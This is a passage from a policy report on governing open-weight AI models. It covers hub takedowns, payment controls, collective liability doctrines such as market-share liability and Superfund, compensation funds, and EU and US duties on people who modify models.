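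### Copies, hubs and registries

Websites such as Hugging Face could remove models that no longer refuse dangerous requests. A few accounts supply most of the repackaged copies, so this would affect many downloads at once. Removing the convenient copies would probably discourage some people who build applications with these models, because easy access seems to matter to them.

Deciding what to remove would be harder. A hub that deleted every match in 10a Labs' keyword search would have removed about 5,300 repositories that were false matches. People also use less restricted models for lawful purposes, such as writing violent fiction or testing whether a filter works, so even a correct match isn't proof of harm.

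If a hub removes a version of a model that has no safeguards, a determined user can still find it on another registry, get the file from a friend, or download the ordinary version and remove its safeguards themselves. Removing them may take fewer than 100 training examples, so the hub would have to remove the original model as well to make much difference to such a person, and that would deprive everyone else of it.

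Hubs could act before deletion becomes necessary, for example by not publishing a new derivative until someone has tested it. But the most popular model families get hundreds of new derivatives a day, so only automated tests would be practical, and anyone whose model failed could publish it elsewhere. The control works best on large redistributors, which have more to lose than a person who publishes a single file because they depend on their accounts and followers.

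### Payment services

Banks and payment companies can't block the download of a free model, but they can make it harder to earn money from one. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) mentions blocked transactions as one of several safeguards outside the model. The subscription websites that the Internet Watch Foundation found selling AI-generated abuse images are an obvious target, since their customers have to pay.

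This kind of control is more precise than a tax on computers. A payment company needs to know only what a website sells, not which model it runs or where. Lawful users of private models aren't affected. But payment companies may drop a whole category of business rather than examine each seller, so a legitimate seller of adult art or security tools could lose its account.

Payment controls also do nothing about harms that involve no sale, such as a teenager making a fake nude of a classmate. A scammer does need to receive money, but blocking that money is ordinary fraud prevention and would work just as well against a scammer who writes every email by hand.

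### Would restricting open weights make people safer?

Gomes argues that restrictions may move risk elsewhere instead of reducing it. If people can't get open models legally, they may turn to informal copies, smuggled chips or foreign services that Western regulators can't inspect. Gomes cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This shows that workplace bans don't fully work, but it is weaker evidence about restrictions on open models, because the prohibited tools were public AI services, many of which keep logs.

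The effect on visibility depends on how users respond. A law firm that loses access to private models may switch to a hosted service, where a provider can watch for misuse. That makes the firm's use more visible but reduces its clients' privacy. A scammer may keep last year's model, in which case the restriction would mainly change the behaviour of people who weren't causing the problem.

Restrictions also affect some countries much more than others. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips needed for advanced AI. A university elsewhere can download a small model, adapt it to a local language and run it on an ordinary server. Without open weights, it would depend on a foreign company that could raise prices or withdraw the service.

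AI Frontiers makes a broader case for openness. Outsiders can inspect an open model for hidden faults, specialists can adapt it, and a hospital can use it without sending patient data to the developer. It therefore recommends that governments allow open models by default and restrict them only if strong evidence shows an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't address. It also opposes proposals in the US Congress that would make it a crime to upload or download some unlicensed models.

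The same article concedes that open models are easier to misuse than equivalent closed ones and may be impossible to withdraw if someone discovers a dangerous ability after release. It also argued, in August 2025, that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That is much harder to believe of cyberattacks now that an open model scores 81% on a hacking test even after its developer tried to make it worse at hacking.

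Özcan and colleagues reply that the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't show that open models are safe. If governments wait for clear evidence of harm, they may get it only after the model responsible is on thousands of computers. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of release, in which developers open a model further as they show they can control its risks. They also want common standards, because one company can now publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

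The disagreement is partly about probabilities. Suppose publishing a model's weights is worth $10 million a month more to the public than offering the model only as a hosted service. Delaying publication for another six months of testing would then cost the public $60 million. Suppose also that if the model has a hidden ability that would do $1 billion of harm once the weights are public, the tests have an even chance of finding it in time for the developer to fix it.

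If the chance of such an ability is 20%, the extra tests prevent 100 million dollars of expected harm and are worth the delay. If the chance is 5%, they prevent only 25 million dollars, and the developer should publish now. The two policies are equally good at 12%. These numbers are invented, but this example shows how people who agree that weights can't be recalled may still disagree about releasing them.

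There is also some common ground on evaluation before release. AI Frontiers would accept, if necessary, requiring developers to get an outside evaluation, share the results with a government institute and explain their release decision in writing. Özcan and colleagues would also let bad results prevent a release. An evaluation would have to include attempts to remove the safeguards, since users will try to do the same. Its cost would fall on a few developers rather than on everyone who owns a computer.

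Such a requirement would be most useful for abilities that no open model has yet. It would do little about fake reviews and ordinary scam emails, because models that people already have on their own machines can write them well.

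## Who pays when a harm cannot be traced to one deployment?

Input controls do little about models that people have already downloaded, so some harm will happen whatever governments do next. Suppose a retired teacher loses $40,000 to a scammer who then disappears. Investigators find that the scam messages came from an altered open-weight model on a rented server. But the scammer has wiped the server, and nobody can tell whose model it was or who altered it. By default, the teacher bears the whole loss. The law could instead make the possible suppliers of the model pay, or set up a fund for victims like her.

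### Four ways to divide a bill

In an ordinary injury suit, the victim has to prove that a particular defendant probably caused the harm, and recovers either full damages or nothing depending on that proof. An exception is collective liability, which is any rule that makes members of a group pay for harm not traced to one of them.

Suppose companies A, B and C sold 50%, 30% and 20% of a product that did $100,000 of harm, and A has gone bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from B or C, and whichever pays can ask the other to contribute. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share. A's $50,000 is an orphan share, the part of a bill owed by someone who is unknown, gone or unable to pay.

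| Rule | What the victim receives | Who bears A's share |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $100,000 | B and C |
| Several liability | $50,000 | The victim |
| Market-share liability, in its usual form | $50,000 | The victim |
| Compensation fund | Up to $100,000 | Everyone who pays into the fund |

Market-share liability is normally a kind of several liability. It uses each company's sales to estimate its share of the harm when nobody knows whose product hurt the victim.

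The best-known American case on untraceable harm involved two hunters who carelessly fired towards a third at about the same time. One shot hit him in the eye, but he couldn't prove whose it was. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), California's Supreme Court held both hunters jointly liable unless one could prove the shot wasn't his. Geistfeld's *The Doctrinal Unity of Alternative Liability and Market-Share Liability* (2006) says courts have widely accepted this rule. The rule is much harder to apply when there are hundreds of possible culprits and most of them aren't in court.

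### A drug from hundreds of companies

From 1947 to 1971, millions of pregnant American women took DES, a synthetic hormone that was supposed to prevent miscarriages. Scientists then found that it raised the risk of rare cancers in these women's daughters. The cancers took at least ten years to appear, as Rostron recounts in *Beyond Market Share Liability* (2004), and by then most mothers couldn't remember the brand and many pharmacies had lost their records. Hundreds of companies had made the drug using essentially the same formula.

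In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed a daughter to sue a group of manufacturers without identifying which one had supplied the drug her mother took, as long as the group represented a substantial share of the market. The court took the idea from a 1978 article by a law student, Naomi Sheiner. The court later made clear that each company owed only its own share of the damages.

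The rule is meant to make a company's total payments roughly match the harm it caused, even though no one knows which women its pills injured. If 1,000 women each suffered $1 million of harm, a company with 10% of the market probably caused about 100 of the injuries, or $100 million of harm. If it pays 10% of every woman's damages, it also pays $100 million.

A company in California could still avoid liability by proving that it hadn't made the pills in question. New York eliminated this defense in 1989. A manufacturer there could owe its share even if the victim clearly hadn't taken its drug, according to Page's *Write This Down* (2019).

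Many judges found market-share liability too great a departure from the requirement to prove who caused an injury. A company with 10% of the market is 90% likely not to have caused any given injury. Geistfeld cites a count in which at most twenty American jurisdictions had decided whether to accept market-share liability, and nine of them had rejected it. He defends it as an extension of the hunters' rule, because the victim has proved that the group caused the harm and each member pays only for its part in the group.

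### Adjusting for unequal risk

Courts have rarely applied the rule beyond DES. Rostron found only a handful of reported cases in nearly 25 years, involving products such as asbestos brake pads and a petrol additive. In 2005 Wisconsin's Supreme Court extended its own version to the pigment in lead paint, but the state legislature later restricted it.

The usual obstacle is that courts require the product to be "fungible". Rostron points out that judges have used this word for products that are interchangeable, look alike or are equally dangerous. Only equal danger matters for dividing liability. If one company's pills were three times as dangerous as another's, their sales would be a poor measure of the harm each company had done.

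A New Jersey appeals judge proposed a solution in 1987, in a case about a childhood vaccine. One manufacturer said its vaccine caused fewer injuries than the others and that it could measure the difference. The judge would have reduced its share accordingly. In general:

share of the bill = (market share × relative risk) / (sum of market share × relative risk for all suppliers)

Suppose three suppliers have 50%, 30% and 20% of the market, and the third supplier's product is three times as risky as each of the others. Multiplying each supplier's market share by its relative risk gives 50, 30 and 60, which add up to 140. The suppliers therefore owe 36%, 21% and 43% of the bill, so the third owes the most despite having the smallest market share.

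New Jersey's Supreme Court overturned the decision in 1989. It worried that collective liability would discourage vaccine production, and noted that Congress had already created a compensation scheme. Rostron criticizes the court for treating the case as if damages could only be divided by sales, without adjusting for risk.

### The cases against gun makers

Gun makers resemble AI developers more closely than drug makers do, because the harm usually depends on a third party misusing the product. In 1999 a federal jury in New York awarded $4 million in the case of Stephen Fox, whom a juvenile had shot with an illegally bought handgun. The police never found the gun, but a cartridge case showed that it was .25 calibre. The jury divided liability among three manufacturers by their shares of the market for .25 calibre handguns, which were 0.23%, 6.03% and 6.8%. Together they would have owed about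 $522,000, or 13% of the award.

The gun manufacturers never had to pay, because New York's highest court rejected the theory in 2001. It did so partly because they had marketed their guns in different ways and so hadn't all contributed equally to the illegal market. The court also rejected the underlying claim that they had been negligent.

Rostron, who had worked on several gun cases as a lawyer for a gun-control group, suggested dividing liability by crime data instead of sales. The federal firearms agency traced more than 240,000 guns in fiscal year 2002. Rifles and shotguns made up about 55% of guns sold but less than a quarter of those traced. By this measure, a handgun was more than three and a half times as likely as a long gun to turn up in a criminal investigation. Critics replied that the guns police trace aren't a random sample, though some large cities had begun to trace every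 crime gun they recovered.

In 2005, Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their products. The Supreme Court relied on it in 2025 to reject a suit by Mexico. The gun cases show that collective liability can fail because judges find the suppliers too different from one another or because legislators protect the industry.

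An AI version of Rostron's proposal would need a large set of records of crimes in which investigators had identified the model used, and no such set exists. Download counts are a poor substitute for sales figures because they don't show how many people use a model.

Relative risk is just as uncertain. In Sokhansanj's tests, models with weakened safeguards complied with harmful requests about four times as often as ordinary models did. If 2% of deployments ran such models and each was four times as risky, the formula would assign them about 8% of the harm. But people who plan crimes probably seek out these models, so the real difference in risk could be much larger. If each were 100 times as risky, their share would be 67%, and a court would have little basis for choosing between the two figures.

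### People who can't pay

Even when a court can identify who caused the harm, that person may not be able to pay for it. Suppose a nutritionist runs a model that gives clients diet advice and has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 million of harm. A $500 filter that removes the risk would prevent $10,000 of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying.

But the nutritionist has only $10,000 to lose. Without the filter, their expected loss is 1% of $10,000, or $100, so buying the filter makes no financial sense. The nutritionist has the same incentive to be careful as if the worst possible harm were $10,000. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is worst when small deployers can cause large harms.

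Large companies can also cause more harm than they can pay for. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might do $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three levels of safety. Under strict liability, it must pay for any harm its model causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care.

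The table shows the cost of each safety level plus the developer's expected loss from lawsuits, in millions of dollars. It assumes that a developer who meets the court's standard of care owes nothing.

| Safety level | Spending | Chance of disaster | Total under strict liability | Total if the court requires "advanced" | Total if the court requires "comprehensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
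| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 200 | 200 |

Comprehensive safety is best for society because it costs $150 million more than advanced safety but prevents another $800 million of expected harm. But under strict liability, the developer chooses basic safety. A negligence rule that requires advanced safety works better because the developer saves $10 million by complying. This supports Ramakrishnan's view that negligence gives developers a better incentive when a disaster would bankrupt them.

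The advantage disappears if the court sets the standard at the level society would want. Comprehensive safety costs $200 million, and the developer would rather spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy. In this example, no liability rule alone can make the developer choose the best option, because the most it can lose is a small fraction of the harm.

### How Superfund pays for missing polluters

American law on toxic waste has dealt with missing and bankrupt polluters since 1980, when Congress passed Superfund. The government can require past and present owners of a contaminated site to pay for the cleanup, along with companies that sent waste there. Liability is strict and usually joint and several, so a solvent company may have to cover the shares of polluters that are missing or bankrupt. That company can sue the other responsible parties to recover part of the cost, but this doesn't help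 if they no longer exist.

The government sometimes softens the rule. Under a 1996 policy, the EPA can reduce the bill for companies that agree to carry out a clean-up, by up to a quarter of the expected clean-up cost, to compensate them for part of the orphan share. Courts can also divide the bill if the evidence gives them a reasonable basis for doing so.

In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), a case that resembles the problem of small AI deployments, the courts decided what share of cleanup costs two railways owed. A small farm-chemical distributor in California had spilled pesticides for years and then gone out of business. The railways had owned 19% of the site and leased that part to the distributor for 45% of the time it operated. About two-thirds of the contamination that needed cleaning up came from chemicals spilled on the railways' land. The trial judge multiplied these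 three fractions to get about 6%, then raised the figure to 9% to allow for error. The Supreme Court upheld that share.

The court also ruled that Shell, which had supplied some of the chemicals, owed nothing. Shell had known that some of its product would spill during deliveries, but it hadn't intended to dispose of waste. The government therefore had to pay most of the cost. A similar approach to AI would protect a developer from liability if it knew that some people would misuse its model but didn't want them to.

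Congress also taxed the oil and chemical industries to pay for clean-ups where nobody else could. The taxes lapsed at the end of 1995, and general taxpayers gradually took over the cost. In 2022 the government resumed taxing 42 raw materials used to make other chemicals, at 44 cents to $9.74 a ton. It resumed a separate tax on oil the following year.

A feedstock tax raises money from a few large producers without anyone having to trace a spill. But a careful company pays the same rate per ton as a careless one, so the tax gives neither company a reason to spill less per ton. Superfund, though broad, also excludes pollution from the normal use of fertiliser, so it leaves out much of the runoff problem.

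### Should AI developers pay?

The most direct proposal for the teacher's case is in Lior's *Holding AI Accountable* (2024). Lior argues that market-share liability would suit AI because a few large companies dominate the industry, their models work in similar ways, and some harms may take years to appear, as with DES. Lior adds that the rule would encourage companies to track the products they release. Where several parties jointly control an AI system, Lior would hold them jointly and severally liable.

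If the teacher sued under market-share liability, the court would first have to define the market. The altered model might have come from any of several developers, including Chinese companies that an American court would struggle to collect from. The developers' models differ in how easily people can misuse them, so judges who require the products to be equally dangerous would probably reject the claim. Whoever removed the safeguards may have contributed more to the harm than the original developer, but has no market share and can't be found.

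*Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) argues that giving a model away for free should not make its developer immune from liability. Courts once protected charities from lawsuits on similar grounds but have largely abandoned that protection. Something given away for free can still be dangerous if the giver was careless. If courts accepted Choi's argument, developers could not defeat the teacher's claim merely by calling their models open source, but she would still have to show which developer to sue and what it did wrong.

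Ramakrishnan also wants developers to be liable for carelessness but opposes general strict liability, partly because developers don't capture all the benefits of their models. Suppose a release earns its developer $10 million, gives other people $60 million of benefits and, despite reasonable care, does $20 million of harm. The net benefit to society is $50 million. But if the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $10 million by releasing the model, so it would keep the model private.

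Supporters of strict liability reply that the government could subsidize developers for the public benefits. Ramakrishnan doubts that officials could measure these benefits across so many uses. A general subsidy also wouldn't stop developers from blocking useful answers that carried a risk of lawsuits. To prevent that, a subsidy would have to reward particular abilities in particular circumstances, which would be very hard to administer.

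The case for negligence is stronger when someone has altered the model. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a university carelessly fine-tunes a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives the wrong diagnosis. The university should probably pay, but charging the model's developer seems unfair unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. This argument is weaker for the teacher's scammer, because developers know that some people will remove their models' safeguards. A court could therefore ask whether it was reasonable to publish the weights anyway.

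Ramakrishnan acknowledges a perverse incentive here. A company that hosts a model can keep logs that help a victim prove what happened, but one that publishes the weights has no such logs. Publication may therefore make misuse more likely and a successful lawsuit less likely. A negligence rule can partly correct this if courts are willing to treat publication itself as careless.

The teacher's claim would probably still fail. Ramakrishnan notes that judges sometimes accept weak evidence about the cause of an injury when the defendant was clearly careless. But this doesn't help a court choose among five developers who might each have supplied the model. The hunters' rule doesn't help either, because courts generally require proof that everyone who might have caused the harm was at fault. If only four of the five developers were careless, all five could escape liability.

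### The law at the end of 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove negligence. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely.

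The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This should protect a hobbyist who publishes an altered model for free. A company that builds the hobbyist's model into a commercial product can still be liable for defects in it. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large developer that gives away weights to attract paying customers, since the release may count as commercial. Some open-weight models have licences that restrict their use, so they may not qualify as open source.

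If someone substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market, the directive treats that person as the manufacturer. When several businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any one of them. But the teacher could not use the directive to recover money lost to a scam, because it covers only injury, property damage and lost data. The directive also doesn't apply to models that companies put on the market before its start date, even if people keep using them.

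The EU had planned a second directive to help victims bring negligence claims over AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a further difficulty when the parties are in different countries. If a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot from an American open model and the chatbot gives bad advice, it is fairly easy to hold the local company responsible, but the law on the American developer's responsibility remains unsettled.

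The United States has no general liability law for AI, so most cases depend on state courts and older rules about injuries. Courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product. In 2025, a federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product in a case against Character Technologies, but Ramakrishnan lists open-source release among the situations that product liability may not cover. California and New York have passed laws requiring the largest developers to disclose their safety precautions, and these disclosures may help victims prove carelessness.

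Two Senate bills introduced in 2025 would assign liability differently. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court. A deployer that substantially modified a system could be liable as if it were the developer. The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from some suits over professional use of their systems if they published enough information about those systems.

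The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, has written a much stricter model bill for state legislatures. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable when a defective frontier model causes harm, provided that their own conduct was a direct enough cause. The developer could avoid liability by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model, unless the developer should have known that releasing the model would make that alteration possible.

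This would probably keep developers responsible for models whose safeguards other people had removed, since removing them is now common. It would also encourage developers to make safeguards harder to remove. But the teacher would still have to identify the model before she could hold its developer liable. Developers might also hold back useful releases, because they could have to pay the whole bill when the person who misused their model had disappeared.

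### Insurance or a common fund

Insurance can make up for a deployer's lack of money. In the nutritionist's case, an insurer would have to charge at least $10,000 a year to cover a 1% chance of $1 million of harm. If the insurer could check that the nutritionist had installed the $500 filter, it could charge almost nothing, which would give the nutritionist a good reason to install it.

Lior argues that insurers could encourage caution while courts and legislators work out the rules. Some insurers already cover AI risks, including financial losses from chatbot errors. But they need data to set prices, and, as with other insurance, people with good cover may take less care. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from ordinary business liability policies.

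Insurance would work best for businesses that deploy AI openly. A government could require a clinic to insure its diagnostic model, for instance, because it already licenses the clinic. It couldn't enforce the same requirement on everyone who runs a model on a laptop. Scammers wouldn't buy insurance, and insurers normally refuse to pay for harm that a customer causes on purpose.

A compensation fund could pay the teacher without finding the scammer or the model. The United States has had one for vaccine injuries since the 1980s. It pays people for certain injuries without requiring them to prove negligence or identify the manufacturer. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Rostron notes that the fund caps payments for deaths at $250,000 and that critics doubt whether it compensates injured children efficiently.

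Tran considers similar pools for AI harms that cross borders, but questions whether taxpayers should cover the risks of private companies. The AI industry could pay instead. The EU directive allows member states to compensate victims, preferably through schemes that don't rely on public money, when every liable party is insolvent or no longer exists, or when nobody can be held liable.

The cost might be manageable. Under the invented assumptions used earlier for fraud, small deployments cost American victims between $22 million and $223 million a year. A levy of 0.22% on $100 billion of AI revenue would just about cover the higher figure. But developers who give their models away may have little revenue to tax, so companies that sell hosted services would pay for much of the harm from models they didn't make. Like the chemical tax, the levy would also do little to encourage care unless it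 were lower for developers with better safeguards.

The fund would also have to decide which claims to accept. If it paid only for scams that used a privately run AI model, every fraud victim would have a reason to say that one was involved, and officials could rarely check. Ramakrishnan questions whether a government compensation scheme should be limited to AI injuries at all. A fund for all serious fraud would cost far more, as the FBI recorded $20.9 billion of losses from online crime in 2025. But the teacher would only have to prove that someone had defrauded her.

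## Can small deployers be given duties directly or made traceable?

The retired teacher's lawsuit would probably fail because nobody could identify who had run or altered the model. A government could try to prevent such cases by giving deployers duties in advance or making their models easier to trace. Water regulators have managed to impose duties on polluters who are large or easy to find, but AI law so far places almost no duties on small deployers. The available tracing tools mostly identify people who aren't hiding, so they are more useful against carelessness than against fraud.

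### Paying farmers to pollute less

Most American runoff programmes ask farmers to follow standards for practices such as planting trees along a stream or growing a winter cover crop, and the programmes pay part of the cost. The Everglades farms are an exception, because they need such practices to get a permit. One of the largest programmes covers the Chesapeake Bay, which receives water from six states and Washington, D.C. In 2010 the EPA set limits on the nitrogen, phosphorus and sediment entering the bay, and the states agreed to have the necessary practices in place by 2025.

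The Chesapeake Bay Program's *Chesapeake Bay watershed jurisdictions continue working toward nitrogen and phosphorus goals* gives the results at the deadline, in millions of pounds a year:

| Pollutant | 2009 | 2025 | Goal | Share of the planned cut achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 297.1 | 252.7 | 219.5 | 57% |
| Phosphorus | 16.8 | 13.2 | 12.8 | 90% |
| Sediment | 18,800 | 17,600 | 18,600 | 100% |

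Even the nitrogen cut came mostly from outside the voluntary part of the programme. Upgrades to sewage plants, which are point sources with permits, produced 64% of it. An independent evaluation by the Chesapeake Bay Program's Scientific and Technical Advisory Committee, *Achieving Water Quality Goals in the Chesapeake Bay* (2023), found that a decade of work on nonpoint sources had cut nitrogen by only 3 million pounds a year, when the goal required tens of millions. Cuts from runoff sources have been larger since 2020. The states will keep working towards the old targets until 2030, then plan for revised ones due by 2040.

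The committee blamed the shortfall partly on the incentives. Farmers readily adopt practices that also improve their soil, but a grant that covers part of the cost doesn't persuade them to adopt the practices that would reduce pollution most. More money for the same grants therefore probably wouldn't meet the goal. The committee preferred paying for measured results, with new requirements in some places.

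It also doubted that the practices work as well as the programme assumes. The official figures come from a model that credits each practice with an expected reduction. In the model, the bay had nearly met its phosphorus goal, but river monitoring stations found little sign that concentrations had fallen. Some of this may be delay, since phosphorus can take years to leave a watershed. The problem is harder to notice because the accounting rules reward officials for counting practices.

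A voluntary code for AI deployers would probably have a similar pattern of success. People might well set a password on an exposed model to stop strangers from using their electricity. They would have less reason to keep logs that might help a fraud victim. A government that counted signatories would also know very little about how much harm the code had prevented.

### How some diffuse sources came under permits

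American regulators have sometimes gone further and required permits for pollution that once looked too scattered to control. They did this in three quite different ways.

Regulators sort animal feedlots by size. A feedlot with at least 1,000 beef cattle counts as a large operation and needs a permit if it discharges waste into public waters. Smaller feedlots need one only in certain cases, such as when a ditch carries their waste to a stream. Even with large operations, regulators may have to discover a discharge before they can require a permit, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that the EPA could not make a feedlot apply for one before it had discharged anything.

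Rain that runs off city streets carries oil, litter and dog waste from thousands of properties. In 1987 Congress required permits for city storm drains, which are held by the city rather than by each household. The city must look for illegal connections, police building sites and teach residents what not to pour down a drain, but it doesn't have to measure what each resident contributes.

California's Central Valley has tens of thousands of growers, and federal law exempts runoff from their irrigated fields, so state regulators used California's own water law. Since 2003, most growers have met their obligations by joining a coalition, which samples the water and reports for its members. Growers also record how much nitrogen they apply and how much leaves in the harvest. Under a 2018 state order, coalitions give regulators these records with anonymous identifiers and follow up with growers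 whose figures are unusually high.

For AI, the city's permit is the most promising approach. A hosting company is like the city that owns the drains, because it can find exposed machines on its network and warn customers without reading what their models write. A coalition of deployers seems much harder to form, because someone running a model on a laptop can avoid both the coalition and the regulator. A grower can't hide an almond orchard from the state, so one who stays out of the growers' coalition has to deal with the regulator alone.

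### Lighter terms for polluters who install a meter

Regulators could also let polluters choose whether to have their pollution measured. *Regulating pollution with endogenous monitoring* (Millock, Sunding and Zilberman, 2002) points out that whether a source is point or nonpoint depends partly on the cost of a meter. It proposes that polluters who install a meter pay tax on their measured pollution and that polluters without one pay a fixed fee.

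The follow-up paper *Policy for the Adoption of New Environmental Monitoring Technologies* (Millock, Xabadia and Zilberman, 2012) describes the principle as "Guilty until Proven Innocent". California's low-carbon fuel rules similarly apply a cautious figure for a fuel's carbon content unless the supplier pays to verify a better one.

A polluter gains by installing a meter if:

fee without a meter > fixed fee with a meter + tax on measured pollution + profit lost by polluting less + cost of the meter

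One of the ten polluters from the earlier example releases 10 units, each doing 4 dollars of damage. Without a meter, it pays a fixed fee of 40 dollars and has no reason to clean up. With a meter, it cuts 4 units at a cost of 8 dollars and pays 24 dollars of tax on the other 6. If metered polluters don't pay the fixed fee, it will install any meter that costs less than the 8 dollars it saves. This is also the right limit for society, because the meter prevents 16 dollars of damage for 8 dollars of clean-up, a net gain of 8 dollars before the cost of the meter.

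The scheme can lead polluters to buy too many meters when they differ from one another. Suppose a cleaner farm releases only 5 units before making any cuts but would still owe the 40-dollar fee without a meter. With a meter, it would spend 8 dollars on cutting 4 units and pay 4 dollars of tax, so it would be willing to pay up to 28 dollars for the meter. Only 8 dollars of that is the meter's value to society, and the other 20 is what the farm would pay to escape an unfair estimate. Millock and colleagues correct for this by also charging metered polluters a fixed fee. A fee of 20 dollars would bring the most the cleaner farm would pay for a meter back to 8 dollars.

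They also simulated the scheme for an imaginary industry in which a meter costs between 4% and 8% of a firm's profits. Compared with having a regulator who could see all pollution for free, society lost 7.9% under optional metering, 8.5% under compulsory metering, and 10.8% under a fixed fee for everyone. Optional metering's advantage over compulsory metering was small, and it disappeared when the simulation started with heavily polluted water.

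For AI deployments, a meter would be a log that an auditor could read. Most deployers do no harm, so their logs would prevent none, but they would spend almost as much as the fee to prove they were harmless. They would also lose the privacy that led many of them to run a model at home. And the regulator would have to find everyone who refused to keep a log in order to charge them the higher fee.

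A company that rents out servers already bills its customers, so it could let them choose between paying a deposit to run models privately and keeping an encrypted log that only a court can open. A scammer could still keep a false log or run a model on a home computer.

### What the law requires of people who modify models

The EU AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", normally the company that develops the model and puts it on the market. Someone who modifies another company's model can also become a provider, but only if the change is significant. The indicative test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original, as summarised in WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for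 Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the rules supply a substitute, which for models with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that even a modifier who meets the threshold has duties only for the modification, not for the whole model.

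Hardly anyone who fine-tunes a model at home will exceed this limit. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, it would be about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, a third of the number used to train the model. Fine-tuning that model on 100 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations. That is about fifty million times fewer than the limit, but it can be enough to undo the model's safeguards.

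The computing test is only a guide. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission will judge significant changes case by case but expects few current modifications to reach the threshold. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, looks at changes in behaviour instead. A behavioural test could detect when a model that used to refuse most harmful requests starts answering them, but someone would have to run it on each derivative.

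The European Commission's *General FAQ* says providers of open-source models may be exempt from some duties under the EU AI Act, unless the model poses systemic risk. If it does, they must still notify the Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from deployers' duties.

American state laws exclude small deployers more simply, through size thresholds. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 140 times as many as the 8-billion-parameter model needed. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These thresholds resemble the 1,000-cattle rule for feedlots. Larger feedlots usually produce more manure, but a hobbyist with no revenue can publish a model that thousands of people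 use for fraud.

### Should modifiers have duties of their own?

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) is the fullest study of this question. It uses "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies someone else's model, from a student to a multinational company. Rules on the original developer can fail if downstream developers undo its precautions. But downstream developers are numerous, and many lack the knowledge or money to carry out a serious safety assessment.

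Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for those who modify AI models. Under this guidance, a modifier might, for example, update the model's documentation, report incidents, and check for new risks before deployment. They also recommend that governments that regulate the original developers require them to consider how others could modify their models. Modifiers would face direct duties later, if modified models kept causing harm despite these measures.

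Those duties would depend on two questions:

1. Does the law already regulate the original model?
2. Did the modifier knowingly make a significant change to its safeguards, or have another reason to think the change could create unacceptable risk?

Anyone for whom both answers are yes would have to register with the authorities and show either that the modification had not raised the risk too far or that they had taken measures to control it, such as adding safeguards or using the model only in a restricted setting.

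This test is much better aimed than a computing threshold, because removing safeguards counts however little computing it takes. But the first question would exclude many of the models that people run at home. If a law covered only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, someone could strip the safeguards from an 8-billion-parameter model without taking on any duties. Such a limit is reasonable for help with biological weapons, where the most capable models matter most, but it wouldn't affect the supply of models for ordinary scams.

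Registration also depends on people identifying themselves, which someone who publishes an altered model under a false name is unlikely to do. The duty could still be useful if it gave websites a simple reason to remove unregistered models without first proving that anyone had misused them.

Williams and colleagues found few verified cases in which a modified model had caused a specific injury, perhaps because investigators rarely establish which model someone used. This lack of evidence is a good reason to improve incident reports before imposing duties on everyone who fine-tunes a model.

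Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, start with organisations that already have a regulator, such as banks. Under their approach, a bank would remain the main party responsible for an AI agent it uses, even if another firm adapted the agent from a developer's model. The adapter and the developer would share responsibility according to what each contributed, knew and could prevent. This could help with small deployments in clinics or financial firms, which a regulator can already question, but not with those run by private individuals, who have no regulator.

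### Can records show where a model came from?

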